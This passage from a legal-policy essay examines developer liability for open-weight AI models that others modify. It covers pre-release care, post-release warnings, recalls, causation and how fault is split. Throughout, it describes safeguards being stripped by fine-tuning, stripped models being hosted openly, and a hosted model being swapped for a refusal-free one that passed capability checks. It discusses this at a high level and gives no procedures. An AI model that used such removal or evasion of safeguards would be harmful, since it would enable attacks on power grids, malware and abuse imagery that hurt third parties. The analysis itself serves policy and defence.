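Moonshot nevertheless deserves some credit for its account of how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write working attacks, which Maier found unusually frank for a product launch. Publishing such figures warns buyers and defenders, but it also gives a future plaintiff evidence that the developer knew what the model could do.

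### Reasonable care when there is no second chance

A developer that gives up control of a model should be held to a higher standard of care before release. Suppose a company would catch nine out of ten attempts to turn its closed model into a weapon. Publishing the model would then make the harm ten times as likely, other things being equal, so under Learned Hand's formula the company should be willing to spend ten times as much to prevent it. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend judging an open-weight model by what a skilled modifier could turn it into, and treating it as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

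Some precautions are cheap enough that a large developer would find it hard to justify omitting them. Fine-tuning is cheap, so a company that could pay for the original training can afford to fine-tune a copy of its model to be dangerous and test it. The company could reply that hardly any of its competitors do so. Judge Learned Hand rejected a similar defense in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats that went to sea without working radios. He reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to adopt an available precaution.

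Filtering is a more complicated case, because a developer has to do it before the most expensive part of training. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model can't filter the data without starting training again. It would be harsh to call the developer careless for not filtering out a danger that nobody had recognized when training began. But it still has to decide whether to publish the model, and it has the test results when it does.

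Since no known safeguard is permanent, the decision to publish should depend on the result of such a test. If the worst copy that a competent team can produce adds little to what criminals can already get elsewhere, the developer may reasonably publish even with weak safeguards. If that copy would greatly help someone planning a biological attack, safeguards that withstand several hundred training steps are not enough to make publication reasonable. The developer should then keep the model closed, or share it only with people it has vetted, until the danger has fallen.

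Withholding a model also has drawbacks, which a court would have to weigh. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes people toward unapproved tools and foreign providers, where there is less oversight. This is a fair objection to closing every capable model, but a weaker one to delaying a single model that has failed a particular test, because users can turn to many other open-weight models in the meantime.

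The image case is easier. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues consider the science of preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material comparatively mature, and see the main obstacles as a lack of common standards, slow adoption, and safeguards that people can easily remove. They recommend, among other measures, filtering abuse material out of the training data. A company that publishes an image generator today without this filtering can't excuse itself by saying it has no control over what people make with the model, because it controlled the training data.

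## Duties once a harmful modified version is in circulation

A developer that took every reasonable precaution before release can still be at fault for how it responds when it learns, months later, that a dangerous version of its model is spreading. A researcher may send it a link to a copy that someone has trained to write malware, or the police may find offenders sharing a derivative of its image generator.

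American product law has dealt with similar situations involving tires, medicines and machines. Sellers sometimes have to warn people about a product after selling it, but courts almost never hold them liable for failing to recall it unless the government ordered the recall. Product liability law may not cover AI models, especially free ones. But the rule on warnings after a sale is a negligence standard, so a court could apply the same reasoning to an ordinary negligence claim.

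### When a seller must warn after the sale

Section 10 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability makes a seller liable for harm caused by its failure to warn after a sale, if a reasonable person in its position would have given a warning. A reasonable seller would do so if all of the following are true:

1. The seller is aware of a serious danger from the product, or ought to be.
2. It can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
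3. It can communicate the warning effectively, and those people can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Most states now recognize some duty to warn after a sale, though Illinois does not. The duty can apply even if the product was not defective when sold, so a developer could owe a warning about a model that it was reasonable to release. According to the law firm Riker Danzig's guide *After The Sale*, New Jersey gives manufacturers that followed the state of the art at the time of sale an absolute defense to design claims, but courts analyze failure-to-warn claims differently.

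*Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire in 2012, shows how much depends on whether the seller knows where its product went. Roderick Jenks was seriously injured when he fell from the back of a golf car at a racetrack. The manufacturer, Textron, had warned about riding on the back only in a label on the dashboard. Three years before the accident, a lawyer for the family of someone killed in a similar fall had written to Textron asking for a warning on the back of the cars. There was also evidence that Textron knew which dealer owned the car, because the dealer used to ask it for replacement labels. The court allowed the claim that Textron should have provided a later warning to go forward.

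The Minnesota Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion in *Great N. Ins. Co. v. Honeywell Int'l, Inc.* (2018). McMillan Electric made motors for home ventilators, and some time after 2003 the ventilator company told it that some of the ventilators had caught fire. In 2012 another one damaged a house in Minnesota. The court accepted that McMillan knew about the danger and that it was serious enough to justify a warning. But McMillan had sold the motors only to the ventilator company and had no record of whose homes they ended up in, including those of about 18,000 American customers. Since McMillan could not identify or reach the owners, the court held that it owed them no warning.

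An open-weight developer would cite McMillan's case because it, like McMillan, supplies a component that other people build into products for strangers. The comparison is good, but McMillan knew that the ventilator company was already warning customers, at least in Canada, whereas a developer may be the only one who understands what is wrong with a derivative. Unlike a motor manufacturer, a developer can also post a notice on the page where people download its model.

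### Warning people the developer cannot name

A developer might still have a duty to warn about a dangerous derivative that it considers somebody else's product. In New York, modification does not always end a manufacturer's duty to warn, as Luis Liriano's meat-grinder case showed. In another New York appeal, available at FindLaw, a manufacturer had learned that a customer planned to disable a machine's safety devices. The court left for trial whether the manufacturer had adequately warned the customer of the consequences. A developer that receives a report about a particular derivative has similar knowledge, but it may not know whom to warn.

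A warning, whether early or late, is useless to people who deliberately removed a model's safeguards or who downloaded the model because someone else had removed them. A decision published by the New York Courts repeats the rule from Liriano's case that there is no duty to warn when a warning would add nothing to the user's understanding of the danger.

Many careless modifiers share their work under an account on a model-hosting site, where the developer can find and contact them. Some may not have realized that the derivative they built on was already flawed. The developer usually cannot find or contact people who download the model and use it privately. A notice on the download page will reach new users, but people who already have a copy may never visit the page again.

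The potential victims may be easier to find than the users. If a developer in the stripped-safeguard case learns that its model can exploit a particular weakness in power-grid software, it can contact the companies that run the software. These companies are few, probably don't know about the danger, and can repair the weakness. Section 10 is worded broadly enough to include them, although Jenks and the Minnesota homeowners were users of the product, not bystanders. A court that wants the rule to prevent harm should read it broadly here.

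The hospital case is the easiest. If the developer discovers after handing over the weights that medical fine-tuning makes the model overconfident, it knows which university to tell, and the university can stop using the system that day. This situation meets all of the conditions, and a developer that kept quiet would have a very weak defense.

The rule is awkward because a developer with ten known partners may have to warn all of them, while one with ten million anonymous downloads may not have to warn anyone individually. Law Journal Newsletters' *Practice Tip Recovering Under the Theory of Failure to Issue Post-Sale Warnings* (2004) describes the usual justification for the duty, which is that the manufacturer is in the best position to follow how people use and adapt its product. With open weights, a hosting site is often in a better position. It would therefore be reasonable to require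 a public notice and a message to the main hosting sites instead of individual warnings. Both are inexpensive, and the developer can do them without knowing who has the model.

### Why courts leave recalls to the government

Section 11 of the same Restatement covers recalls and is much narrower. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if it acts unreasonably after the government specifically orders a recall or after it chooses to begin one. Bexis (2024), who blogs about product liability from the defendant's side, lists decisions from across the country that reject any broader duty. The tone is partisan, but the quoted decisions closely agree.

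In *Adams v Genie Indus., Inc* (2010), a case about a man who fell from a personnel lift, the New York Court of Appeals upheld the verdict that the lift was badly designed, but ruled that the jury should not have considered whether the manufacturer was careless in failing to recall or retrofit it. According to a passage quoted in Abnormal Use's *New York High Court Affirms Plaintiff’s Verdict in Lift Case* (2010), the man had offered no evidence that the manufacturer learned anything after the sale, so his recall claim merely repeated his design claim. The court noted that New York had never imposed a duty to recall, but its wording leaves open whether facts learned after a sale might create one. A developer that receives alarming news about a modified version of its model has learned facts of that kind.

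The Restatement's commentary gives two reasons for the rule. Manufacturers keep making their products safer, and they would face enormous costs if every improvement obliged them to recall the older versions. Government agencies are also better than courts at gathering the information needed to decide whether a recall is worthwhile.

The point about improvements applies to AI, since developers often replace their models within months. The point about agencies is less persuasive. Ramakrishnan notes that American regulators can require recalls of cars and pursue recalls of dangerous consumer goods, but that AI development has no comparable system. If courts leave model recalls to an agency, there may currently be no agency able to order them.

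A recall tries to bring back copies people already have, while withdrawal only stops the developer from supplying more. Ramakrishnan cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it keeps offering a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Few popular models would be that harmful. But the principle is sound, because a developer that still offers a model is making a new decision with today's knowledge. If publishing the model for the first time today would be careless, it is hard to see why continuing to distribute it should be acceptable.

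Bexis would disagree, because he reads the Restatement as rejecting any duty to take a legal product off the market without a government order. He quotes *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), in which the California Supreme Court refused to hold a company liable for continuing to sell an over-the-counter medicine. The court gave weight to the Food and Drug Administration's view that warnings were enough while scientists did more research. That reasoning relies on an agency having studied the product, so it gives little reason to excuse a developer whose model no agency has examined.

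### What each step can achieve

The developer can still take several steps, whether or not the law requires them. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, describes many of them. It came out of a workshop that the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, held with the software-hosting company GitHub in April 2024.

A public warning is the quickest response. It helps careless users and gives potential victims time to protect themselves. But it can advertise the modified model to people who want to misuse it, so the developer should describe the danger without naming the file or linking to it. When only a few organizations are at risk, a private message may be better.

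Developers can do more about the derivative itself by notifying the sites that host it. A site can remove the file, suspend the uploader, or keep the file out of search results. Srikumar and colleagues recommend standard reporting forms so that sites can handle many complaints, and suggest that sites report severe cases to the authorities. Sites have more power over people who upload models than over those who download them, because uploaders need an account, and sites cannot see what happens on a user's own computer. Tse and colleagues add that a derivative often loses the original model's use restrictions when someone uploads it again, so a site's staff may not realize that it breaks the developer's terms. The developer can help by telling the site which model the derivative came from and which terms apply.

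The developer may also end the modifier's license, if its terms allow. That gives a cooperative host a clear reason to remove the file. It may also matter to a modifier that is a company with a reputation and assets, but an anonymous criminal will ignore it.

Withdrawing the base model is the most drastic step, but it often achieves less than people expect. A downloaded model can run without any connection to the developer, so deleting the original from a website has no effect on existing copies, and anyone who has a copy can upload it elsewhere. The derivative is usually a complete model too, and keeps working after the base model is withdrawn. Some derivatives are small add-on files that need the base model, but any surviving copy of it will do. Casper and colleagues accept that ending official distribution can make a model much less accessible, but know of no reliable way to stop people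 from using and sharing existing copies.

Withdrawal is still worthwhile if it keeps the model from people who would not bother to look for it elsewhere. But honest users also lose access to the files, and may lose the documentation with them. A developer that withdraws a model should therefore leave the model's page up and use it to explain what went wrong. That page may be the only way to reach people who already have copies.

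A safer successor gives honest users something better to switch to. The developer of a closed model can move everyone to the new version at once, but with open weights, as Tse and colleagues point out, a fix works only if the people who built on the old model choose to adopt it. Someone who wants the dangerous version has good reason not to. If the successor is also more capable, the developer has to consider what people could do with it once they have removed its safeguards.

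Finally, the developer can report the modified version to the authorities, even where no law requires it. The police can try to identify whoever modified the model, which the developer usually cannot do, and security agencies can warn the operators of vulnerable systems. The report is more useful if it includes the model's name, where people are sharing it, and what the developer has found in tests that it can do.

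### Modified image generators

The image case shows how unequal these steps are. Given what Casper and colleagues report about modified image models and child sexual abuse material, the developer of a popular base model could hardly claim now to be unaware of the problem. But warning users would be pointless, because people who download a model made to produce this material want it to do so. Warning victims would not help much either, since most cannot stop a stranger from using their photographs.

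Hosting sites can do the most about a modified model that someone shares openly. Its name, description or sample pictures may reveal its purpose, so staff don't have to guess how people will use it. Srikumar and colleagues propose that hosts enforce rules against models tailored to make intimate images without consent, and that social media companies limit the spread of the pictures. They also want companies that build image applications to detect abuse and let users report it. These measures don't remove the model from the computers of people who already have it.

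The base model's developer can still look for derivatives of this kind and report them to hosts, since it may recognize its own model more easily than anyone else. It can also reconsider whether to keep offering the base model. If it discovers abuse material in the training data, or finds that a safer version would serve ordinary artists equally well, it has little excuse for continuing to distribute the old one. Withdrawing the model won't remove the copies other people already have, but the developer will no longer be supplying new ones.

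### The advantage of not looking

All these duties depend on what the developer knows or should know. A developer that searches hosting sites for dangerous derivatives and finds some must act or explain to a jury why it did not, while one that never searches can say it did not know about them.

Ramakrishnan argues that this problem affects dangerous products in general. Fear of bad publicity already discourages a company from investigating risks, and the prospect of a lawsuit discourages it further. The company's records may help a victim prove that the product caused the injury. They may also show that the company knew about the danger, which can lead to punitive damages, awarded on top of compensation to punish outrageous conduct. Careful records can also help the defense, but the company's lawyers cannot be sure which side they will help more.

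He expects the problem to be worse in AI, because developers face less regulatory pressure to test their products than makers of cars and chemicals do. The public also depends on developers to discover risks that few outsiders have the expertise or access to study. Strict liability would not solve the problem, because evidence of bad conduct would still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. And since a victim would no longer have to prove carelessness, any evidence that the model caused harm would be even more damaging to the developer.

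The law already discourages deliberate ignorance to some extent, because section 10, like the rest of negligence law, also covers what a seller should have known. In the golf-car case, one of Textron's lawyers received the letter about the earlier death but apparently did not share it within the company. The court still treated the letter as part of the evidence that Textron knew about the danger.

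Courts can also avoid rewarding silence. An older Minnesota decision about exploding truck-tire rims counted the manufacturer's own warnings as one reason for finding a duty to warn. The Minnesota Supreme Court recognized in the ventilator case that this might persuade other companies to say nothing, and adopted section 10 partly for that reason. Section 11 still has a similar flaw, because a company may be liable for carrying out a voluntary recall badly but not for failing to start one, unless the government intervenes. A developer should therefore be careful about promising to remove every copy of a derivative, which it cannot do, but it can safely promise to notify the main hosts as long as it does so.

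A "should know" standard is most useful when a search would have found the harmful version. A jury could fairly expect a large developer to search the main hosting sites and read the reports people send it. Tse and colleagues also suggest watching for patterns of abuse on similar closed models, which may reveal how people are using the open ones. But no reasonable search would find a derivative that a criminal keeps on a private computer, and a developer should not be liable for missing it.

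Ramakrishnan proposes that legislatures consider stronger incentives. A developer that loses a lawsuit could owe extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent experts to look for such risks. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable for failing to hire those experts. Legislatures could also penalize a developer for omitting a precaution that a comparable company used, if the precaution might have prevented the catastrophe.

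Extra damages for failing to look would have to be large to make much difference. Suppose that losing a lawsuit would cost a developer $50 million, and that the developer thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing if its files show that it knew about a harmful derivative, but only a 4 percent chance if it never looked. Its expected loss is $5 million if it looks and $2 million if it does not. Doubling the damages for failing to look would raise the $2 million only to $4 million. They would have to be more than two and a half times as large before looking became cheaper. These figures are invented, and they leave out the cost of searching and the harm that a search might prevent. But they show that a penalty is weak if it applies only after a victim has won, because the developer's ignorance makes it harder for the victim to win.

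Ramakrishnan doubts for similar reasons that any change to liability would be enough. He wants the law to require developers of the most advanced models to investigate risks, and to give independent experts or officials the power to check that they do. A fairly modest version of this requirement for modified models could oblige a developer to maintain a channel for reports, search the main hosting sites regularly, and record what it found and did. If the developer failed to do this, a regulator could act without waiting for someone to be hurt.

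## Causation: what the original model contributed to the harm

A developer can be careless and still owe a victim nothing, because the victim must also prove that the carelessness caused the injury. Suppose the developer in the stripped-safeguard case skipped every test it should have run before release. If the attacker already had a program that could shut down the power company, and used the model only to tidy up the code, the skipped tests did not cause the harm.

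Arguments about causation often run four questions together:

1. Would the harm have happened without the model?
2. Would it have happened if the developer had been careful?
3. Did the modifier, or a criminal using the modified copy, break the chain between the developer and the harm?
4. Did the danger come from an ability the base model already had, or from one the modifier added?

Courts usually start with the but-for test, under which something caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. They can apply the test to the model or to the developer's carelessness, and the results may differ. An attacker may have needed the model, for example, even though no reasonable precaution by the developer would have stopped the attack.

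### Harm a model "materially enabled"

SB 1047 covered catastrophes that a model had "caused or materially enabled". "Materially enabled" seems looser than the but-for test, because a model could presumably enable an attack by making it much easier, even if a skilled attacker might have managed without it. The word "materially" ruled out trivial help, but a court would have had to decide how much help was enough.

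The bill's exclusion of publicly available information was closer to a but-for test. If an ordinary person could reasonably have found the same information elsewhere, the model's answer probably made little difference. But in AGORA's copy of the text, the other source could not be a covered model or a derivative of one. A developer could have pointed to a textbook, a website or, apparently, a model too cheap for the bill to cover, but not to a rival's covered model that gave the same instructions.

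Even with both provisions, the attorney general would have had to show that the developer's violation, and not merely the model, had caused the harm before collecting a civil penalty for harm already done.

### Marginal risk

Researchers ask a similar question before any harm has happened. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, meaning how much they increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older tools such as web search already create. An assessor would identify the threat, establish the existing risk and defenses, look for evidence that open models add to the risk, consider how easily the defenses could adapt, and state any assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete.

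They also applied the method to two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because hackers had long had tools for this, defenders could use the same tools, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people. Fine-tuned open models allowed people with no expertise to make images of a particular person, often on an ordinary laptop, although Photoshop had existed for decades and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 sexualized images of women. A victim of such images would therefore have a fairly good answer to the claim that the same thing would have happened anyway.

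The hacking result is out of date. It rested on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Two years later, Ramakrishnan cited Anthropic's announcement that one of its models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. That model was closed, but Moonshot's figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro show that open-weight models have also become much better at hacking. A court would need to know what a model added when its developer released it, so an estimate from February 2024 is of little use for judging a release in 2026.

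Marginal risk also depends on which model is used for comparison. Wallace and colleagues deliberately made a dangerous version of gpt-oss. It added no risk compared with OpenAI's closed model o3, but it may have added a little in biology compared with other open models. The comparison with open models is more useful here because OpenAI can monitor how people use o3 and cut off their access.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers have not agreed on a common baseline. Tse and colleagues write that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools. They also warn that a comparison made at release cannot establish how much harm will follow, because later fine-tuning may weaken the safeguards further.

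### When a model must double the risk

In an ordinary civil case, the victim has to prove that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose the only evidence is statistical. If the chance of an attack is P₀ without the model and P₁ with it, then the model's share of the risk is

(P₁ − P₀) / P₁

The share exceeds one half only if the model more than doubles the risk. Some American courts have used the same threshold in toxic substance cases. The figures below are invented.

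| Chance of an attack without the model | Chance with the model | Model's share of the risk | More likely than not the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 33% | No |
| 2% | 5% | 60% | Yes |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 67% | Yes |

If the model raises the chance of an attack from 2 to 3 percent and an attack then happens, there is only a one-in-three chance that the model made the difference, so the victim loses. If the model raises the chance of an attack from 2 to 5 percent, the chance that it made the difference is three in five, which is enough for the victim to win.

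The last row shows a drawback of this test. If an attack would cost $500 million, the model that raises the chance from 2 to 3 percent adds $5 million to the expected loss, while the model in the last row adds $100,000. Yet the developer of the first model never pays, although it adds fifty times as much to the expected loss, and the developer of the second pays whenever an attack occurs. For this reason, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that limits on risk refer to absolute increases, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than the same rise in deaths from shark attacks. A regulator can follow that advice, but a court applying the but-for test cannot easily do so.

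Trustworthy numbers are also hard to find. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure in which researchers first estimate the risk without language models, using historical frequencies, past incidents and expert advice, and then estimate how much risk the models add. For a kind of attack that has rarely or never happened, nobody can confidently tell a 3 percent risk from a 5 percent risk, even though the difference would decide the case.

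Evidence about the particular attack should therefore count for more than general estimates. If the police recover a laptop showing that the attacker failed for months and succeeded the day after downloading the modified model, the victim has a strong case regardless of the statistics. A model may also make an attack worse without making it more likely. If the attacker would have shut down one substation anyway but shut down ten with the model's help, the model caused the loss of the other nine.

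### When another model would have served

Suppose five companies publish models that are equally useful for attacking power grids, and an attacker uses one of them. Whichever model the attacker chose, its developer can say that the attacker would otherwise have downloaded one of the other four. No single model therefore passes the but-for test, even though the attack would not have happened if all five companies had kept their weights private.

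Courts have dealt with a similar problem in cases about fires. When two people carelessly start separate fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire alone would have destroyed it, courts have generally held both people liable. The comparison is of limited help to victims, because both fires reached the house, while the four unused models played no part in the attack.

It would be fairer to make the defense depend on how the substitutes became available. If the other four companies were careless to publish their models, none of the five should escape liability by pointing to the others. But if the attacker could have used ordinary software, or a model that its developer had good reason to publish, the attack would have happened even if every developer had been careful, and the defense is sound. SB 1047 went further in the victims' favor, because its public-information exclusion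 did not count any other covered model as a substitute, even one whose developer had been careful.

Models already in circulation are a harder case. Nobody can recall them, so a new developer may be right that its model adds almost nothing to what is already available. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) nevertheless rejects using every available model as a baseline, because some widely distributed models lack adequate safeguards, and comparing new models with them could make worse and worse models seem acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls this the "boiling frog" problem.

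If the chance of an attack starts at 2 percent and ten models, released one after another, each add half a percentage point, the chance ends at 7 percent. The first model accounts for 20 percent of the risk at the time of its release and the last for about 7 percent, so no developer would lose under the more-likely-than-not test, even though the ten models together account for 71 percent of the final risk.

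A company may also excuse its release by pointing to models that its competitors have not yet released. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. This excuse is weakest for the developer of the most capable open model, since an attacker cannot get equal help elsewhere.

### Latent and added capabilities

Whether a capability was latent in the original model or added later affects how easily an attacker could have used a different model instead. In the stripped-safeguard case, the hacking ability was latent in the base model. If few other models had that ability, the original developer's contribution was large and hard to replace.

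In the added-capability case, the base model contributed only a general ability to read and reason, which dozens of other models may also offer. The attacker needed a model but not this one, so the victim has a weaker claim that the harm would not have happened without this developer's model.

Experts could sometimes test how much the original model contributed by training several models that were available at the time on the modifier's data and comparing how dangerous the results were. If they were equally dangerous, the data mattered more than the choice of base model. If only one derivative became dangerous, its base model probably had something the others lacked. The experiment requires the modifier's data or a good reconstruction of it, which investigators may not have.

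A model can also contribute to an attack that someone carries out with a different model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that malicious people may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed models. The victim might then know only about the closed model.

### What a careful developer would have prevented

Even if the attacker could not have carried out the attack without the model, the victim must connect the harm to something the developer did wrong. Weil (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that this will often be impossible, because the victim has to identify a specific precaution that would have prevented the injury. A victim who proves that the developer skipped a test must also show that the test would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed it or withheld the model. Since nobody can trace the cause through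 the model's inner workings, Weil would make developers strictly liable.

Weil also thinks courts will not count withholding the model as a precaution. When someone driving an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court considers whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the danger. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of Weil's longer law review article, likewise states that current law does not treat a decision against building or deploying an AI system as reasonable care. *Challenges for Foundation Model Liability and Regulatory Regimes* (2025), a handbook chapter on American law, also presents proof as difficult, though it identifies possible routes to liability.

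Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the rules of proof when those rules would defeat a whole class of plausible claims. When a company fails to warn about a danger, many courts presume that the victim would have followed a proper warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a case about an overdose of a prescription drug, Judge Guido Calabresi went further, reasoning that if an act was careless because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happened, a jury may conclude that the carelessness caused it. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not try to rescue a crewman who had fallen overboard and whom nobody had seen for more than five hours. The court awarded full damages without proof that a rescue attempt would have saved him.

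Ramakrishnan also disagrees about withholding a model. He cites *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a stray cricket ball, in which Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk. *Lance v. Wyeth*, the Pennsylvania drug case, also supports him.

Ramakrishnan makes the stronger argument about what courts can do, but his examples fit some modified models better than others. In the hospital case, a court could reasonably presume that the university would have heeded a warning about overconfidence, but nobody would presume that a stronger safeguard would have made a criminal give up. More fine-tuning defeats even the best tamper-resistant training, so a developer that omitted such training can argue that the attacker would have trained the model a little longer.

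When a determined attacker has modified the model, the victim's most useful claim is that a careful developer would not have published the weights at all. If a court allows this claim, the victim does not have to identify a safeguard that the attacker could not have removed. But the victim must then prove that publication was unreasonable, which is difficult if the model had many good uses, and must still answer the argument that the attacker could have done the same harm with another model.

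Strict liability would remove only part of this burden, because the victim would still have to show that the model caused the harm, which open release makes difficult. Ramakrishnan points out that the developer of a closed model can keep records of use, whereas the victim of an attack with an open-weight model may never learn which model the attacker used. A developer that wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a reason to choose open release, even though it is more dangerous. Under negligence, the risk that a jury will find that choice careless offsets some of this incentive, but strict liability does not depend on carelessness.

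Courts have sometimes helped victims who cannot identify who made the product that hurt them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), which Ramakrishnan also cites, the California Supreme Court allowed women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken to sue its manufacturers without proving which one had made the pills. A court would have less reason to treat the developers of open-weight models alike, because the pills were essentially identical, while the models differ in their abilities and safeguards and some developers may have been careful.

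### Whether a crime breaks the chain

A careless developer can also argue that the attacker's crime was a superseding cause, meaning that the crime, not the release, was the legal cause of the harm. Crimes often count as superseding causes, but under section 449 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, another person's act, even a crime, does not protect a defendant whose conduct was careless precisely because that act was likely. A landlord who carelessly leaves a broken lock on the front door cannot simply blame the burglar, since the lock is there to keep burglars out.

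Safeguards against hacking exist to stop people who want to hack. If publishing a model was careless because someone would probably strip its safeguards and use it to attack a power grid, that attack should not break the chain of causation. This should hold even if one person strips the safeguards and another carries out the attack. But if the developer's only fault was failing to test for biological dangers, and a modifier uses the model to run an investment scam, the scam is unrelated to what made the release careless.

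A modifier's ordinary carelessness is less likely than a crime to break the chain of causation, provided the developer could have expected that carelessness. But suppose the developer in the hospital case failed to warn the university about the model's overconfidence, and the university discovered the problem in its own tests and used the model on patients anyway. A court might well treat the university's decision as the cause of the harm, because a warning would have added nothing to what the university already knew.

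SB 358, a Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, reverses the usual approach by focusing on cases in which everyone after the developer is innocent. The victim would have to show that the AI system did something that would be a civil wrong if a person did it, and that neither the user nor anyone who fine-tuned or scaffolded the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. The bill would help someone whose identity an AI agent stole without being told to, but not the power company, because its attacker intended the harm.

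### Verified harm from modified language models

In March 2025, Williams and colleagues found few verified cases of concrete harm by modifiers. They attributed this to the difficulty of proving causation and to news coverage, which tends to describe the misuse of an AI system without saying which model was behind it or whether anyone had modified it. Their finding fits image models less well, given the evidence Casper and colleagues cite about child sexual abuse material. Newer reports on language models mostly document use and availability rather than harm.

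The best example of the substitution problem is CopyCop, a Russian influence network. The security company Recorded Future (2025) identified two uncensored versions of Meta's Llama-3-8b that the network was probably using to write articles. Yet its report *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* describes the network's methods as broadly unchanged, with marginal improvements. CopyCop was already using language models to plagiarize and rewrite news stories in early March 2024, according to the company's earlier report, *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale*. That was before Meta released Llama 3. The modified models may have made the campaign easier to run or harder to interrupt, but it would almost certainly have existed without them.

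Two reports from November 2026 show how easy it is to get models without safeguards. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) counted more than 6,500 models on the hosting site Hugging Face in July with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed. The site had taken down one model marketed for cyberattacks. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes an attack on Prime Intellect, a company that sells access to open models. An intruder replaced its copy of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with publicly available weights that refused almost no requests. The replacement scored the same on two tests of ability, so ordinary performance checks would not have revealed it. The attack was a verified misuse of a modified model, but the swap alone does not establish that the model injured anyone.

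There is also no verified catastrophe. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* treats such an attack as a credible danger that has yet to occur, and makes nine predictions about how it might happen. The short record is some, but not strong, evidence that serious harm from modified language models has been uncommon, because an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves the developer no log of it.

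## Dividing liability between the original developer and the modifier

A victim may be able to prove that both the original developer and the modifier caused the harm. The law then needs one rule for whether each is liable and another for who bears the loss if one cannot pay. Most writing on AI liability concerns the first rule, but the second may matter more when the modifier is an anonymous criminal.

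### Fault or strict liability

Under negligence law, courts judge each party by its own conduct, so they don't have to decide whose model the derivative is. The developer is liable for careless decisions about training, testing and release, and the modifier for careless decisions about the change. Negligence also covers the most situations. Ramakrishnan points out that it applies whether a developer sells a model, gives it away, lends it to a tester or uses it only internally.

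Its main weakness is that the victim has to find out what the developer did wrong. As Williams and colleagues note, developers know far more than their victims about how models work and how people use them. Ramakrishnan would ease this burden with a "malfunction" doctrine, which would let a jury find carelessness without further evidence if a model did something closely resembling a crime or plainly fell short of the safety people could legitimately expect. The doctrine would help someone harmed by an unmodified model, but it would help less against the original developer of a modified one, because the modifier's carelessness might just as easily explain the behavior.

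If the original developer were strictly liable, an innocent victim would not have to reconstruct decisions made inside the company, and the developer would have a reason to look for precautions that no court had thought of. In *Liability for AI Harms*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Gabriel Weil argues that liability can make developers account for risks to third parties, and that their liability grows with the danger they create. Strict liability makes developers account for those risks most fully, because they cannot avoid it by meeting a standard of care.

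However, a strictly liable developer pays for all the harm its model does, while other people receive much of the benefit. Suppose that publishing a model would earn its developer $20 million, bring other people $500 million in benefits and cause $50 million in expected harm. Publishing it would leave society $470 million better off, but the developer would expect to lose $30 million and so would keep the weights private. Under negligence, a court could count the $500 million when deciding whether publication was reasonable, and this is one of Ramakrishnan's main reasons for preferring negligence. John McGinnis, a Northwestern University law professor quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), similarly warns that strict liability could discourage systems that do far more good than harm.

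Strict liability can even make a developer less careful if a disaster would bankrupt it. For example, a developer worth $1 billion might have a model with a 2 percent chance of causing $10 billion of harm. A $15 million precaution would cut that chance to 1 percent and prevent $100 million of expected harm, so it is clearly worthwhile. But the developer can lose no more than $1 billion, so under strict liability the precaution saves it only $10 million, less than the precaution costs. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing if disaster strikes anyway, so the precaution saves it 2 percent of $1 billion, or $20 million, which is more than it costs. Ramakrishnan accepts that fuller compensation might outweigh this drawback, and he is open to strict liability for a few egregious kinds of behavior, such as encouraging a user's obviously psychotic delusions.

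The law could also make the modifier alone responsible. This is most attractive when the modifier is a competent organization with its own purpose. The university in the hospital case chose the medical data and knows its patients, and Williams and colleagues observe that the modifier may more easily foresee the risks of a change made for one field. Developers would also not be liable for thousands of strangers' projects. The model-hosting site Hugging Face alone reportedly had more than 900,000 models when Williams and colleagues wrote, many of them apparently modified versions of others.

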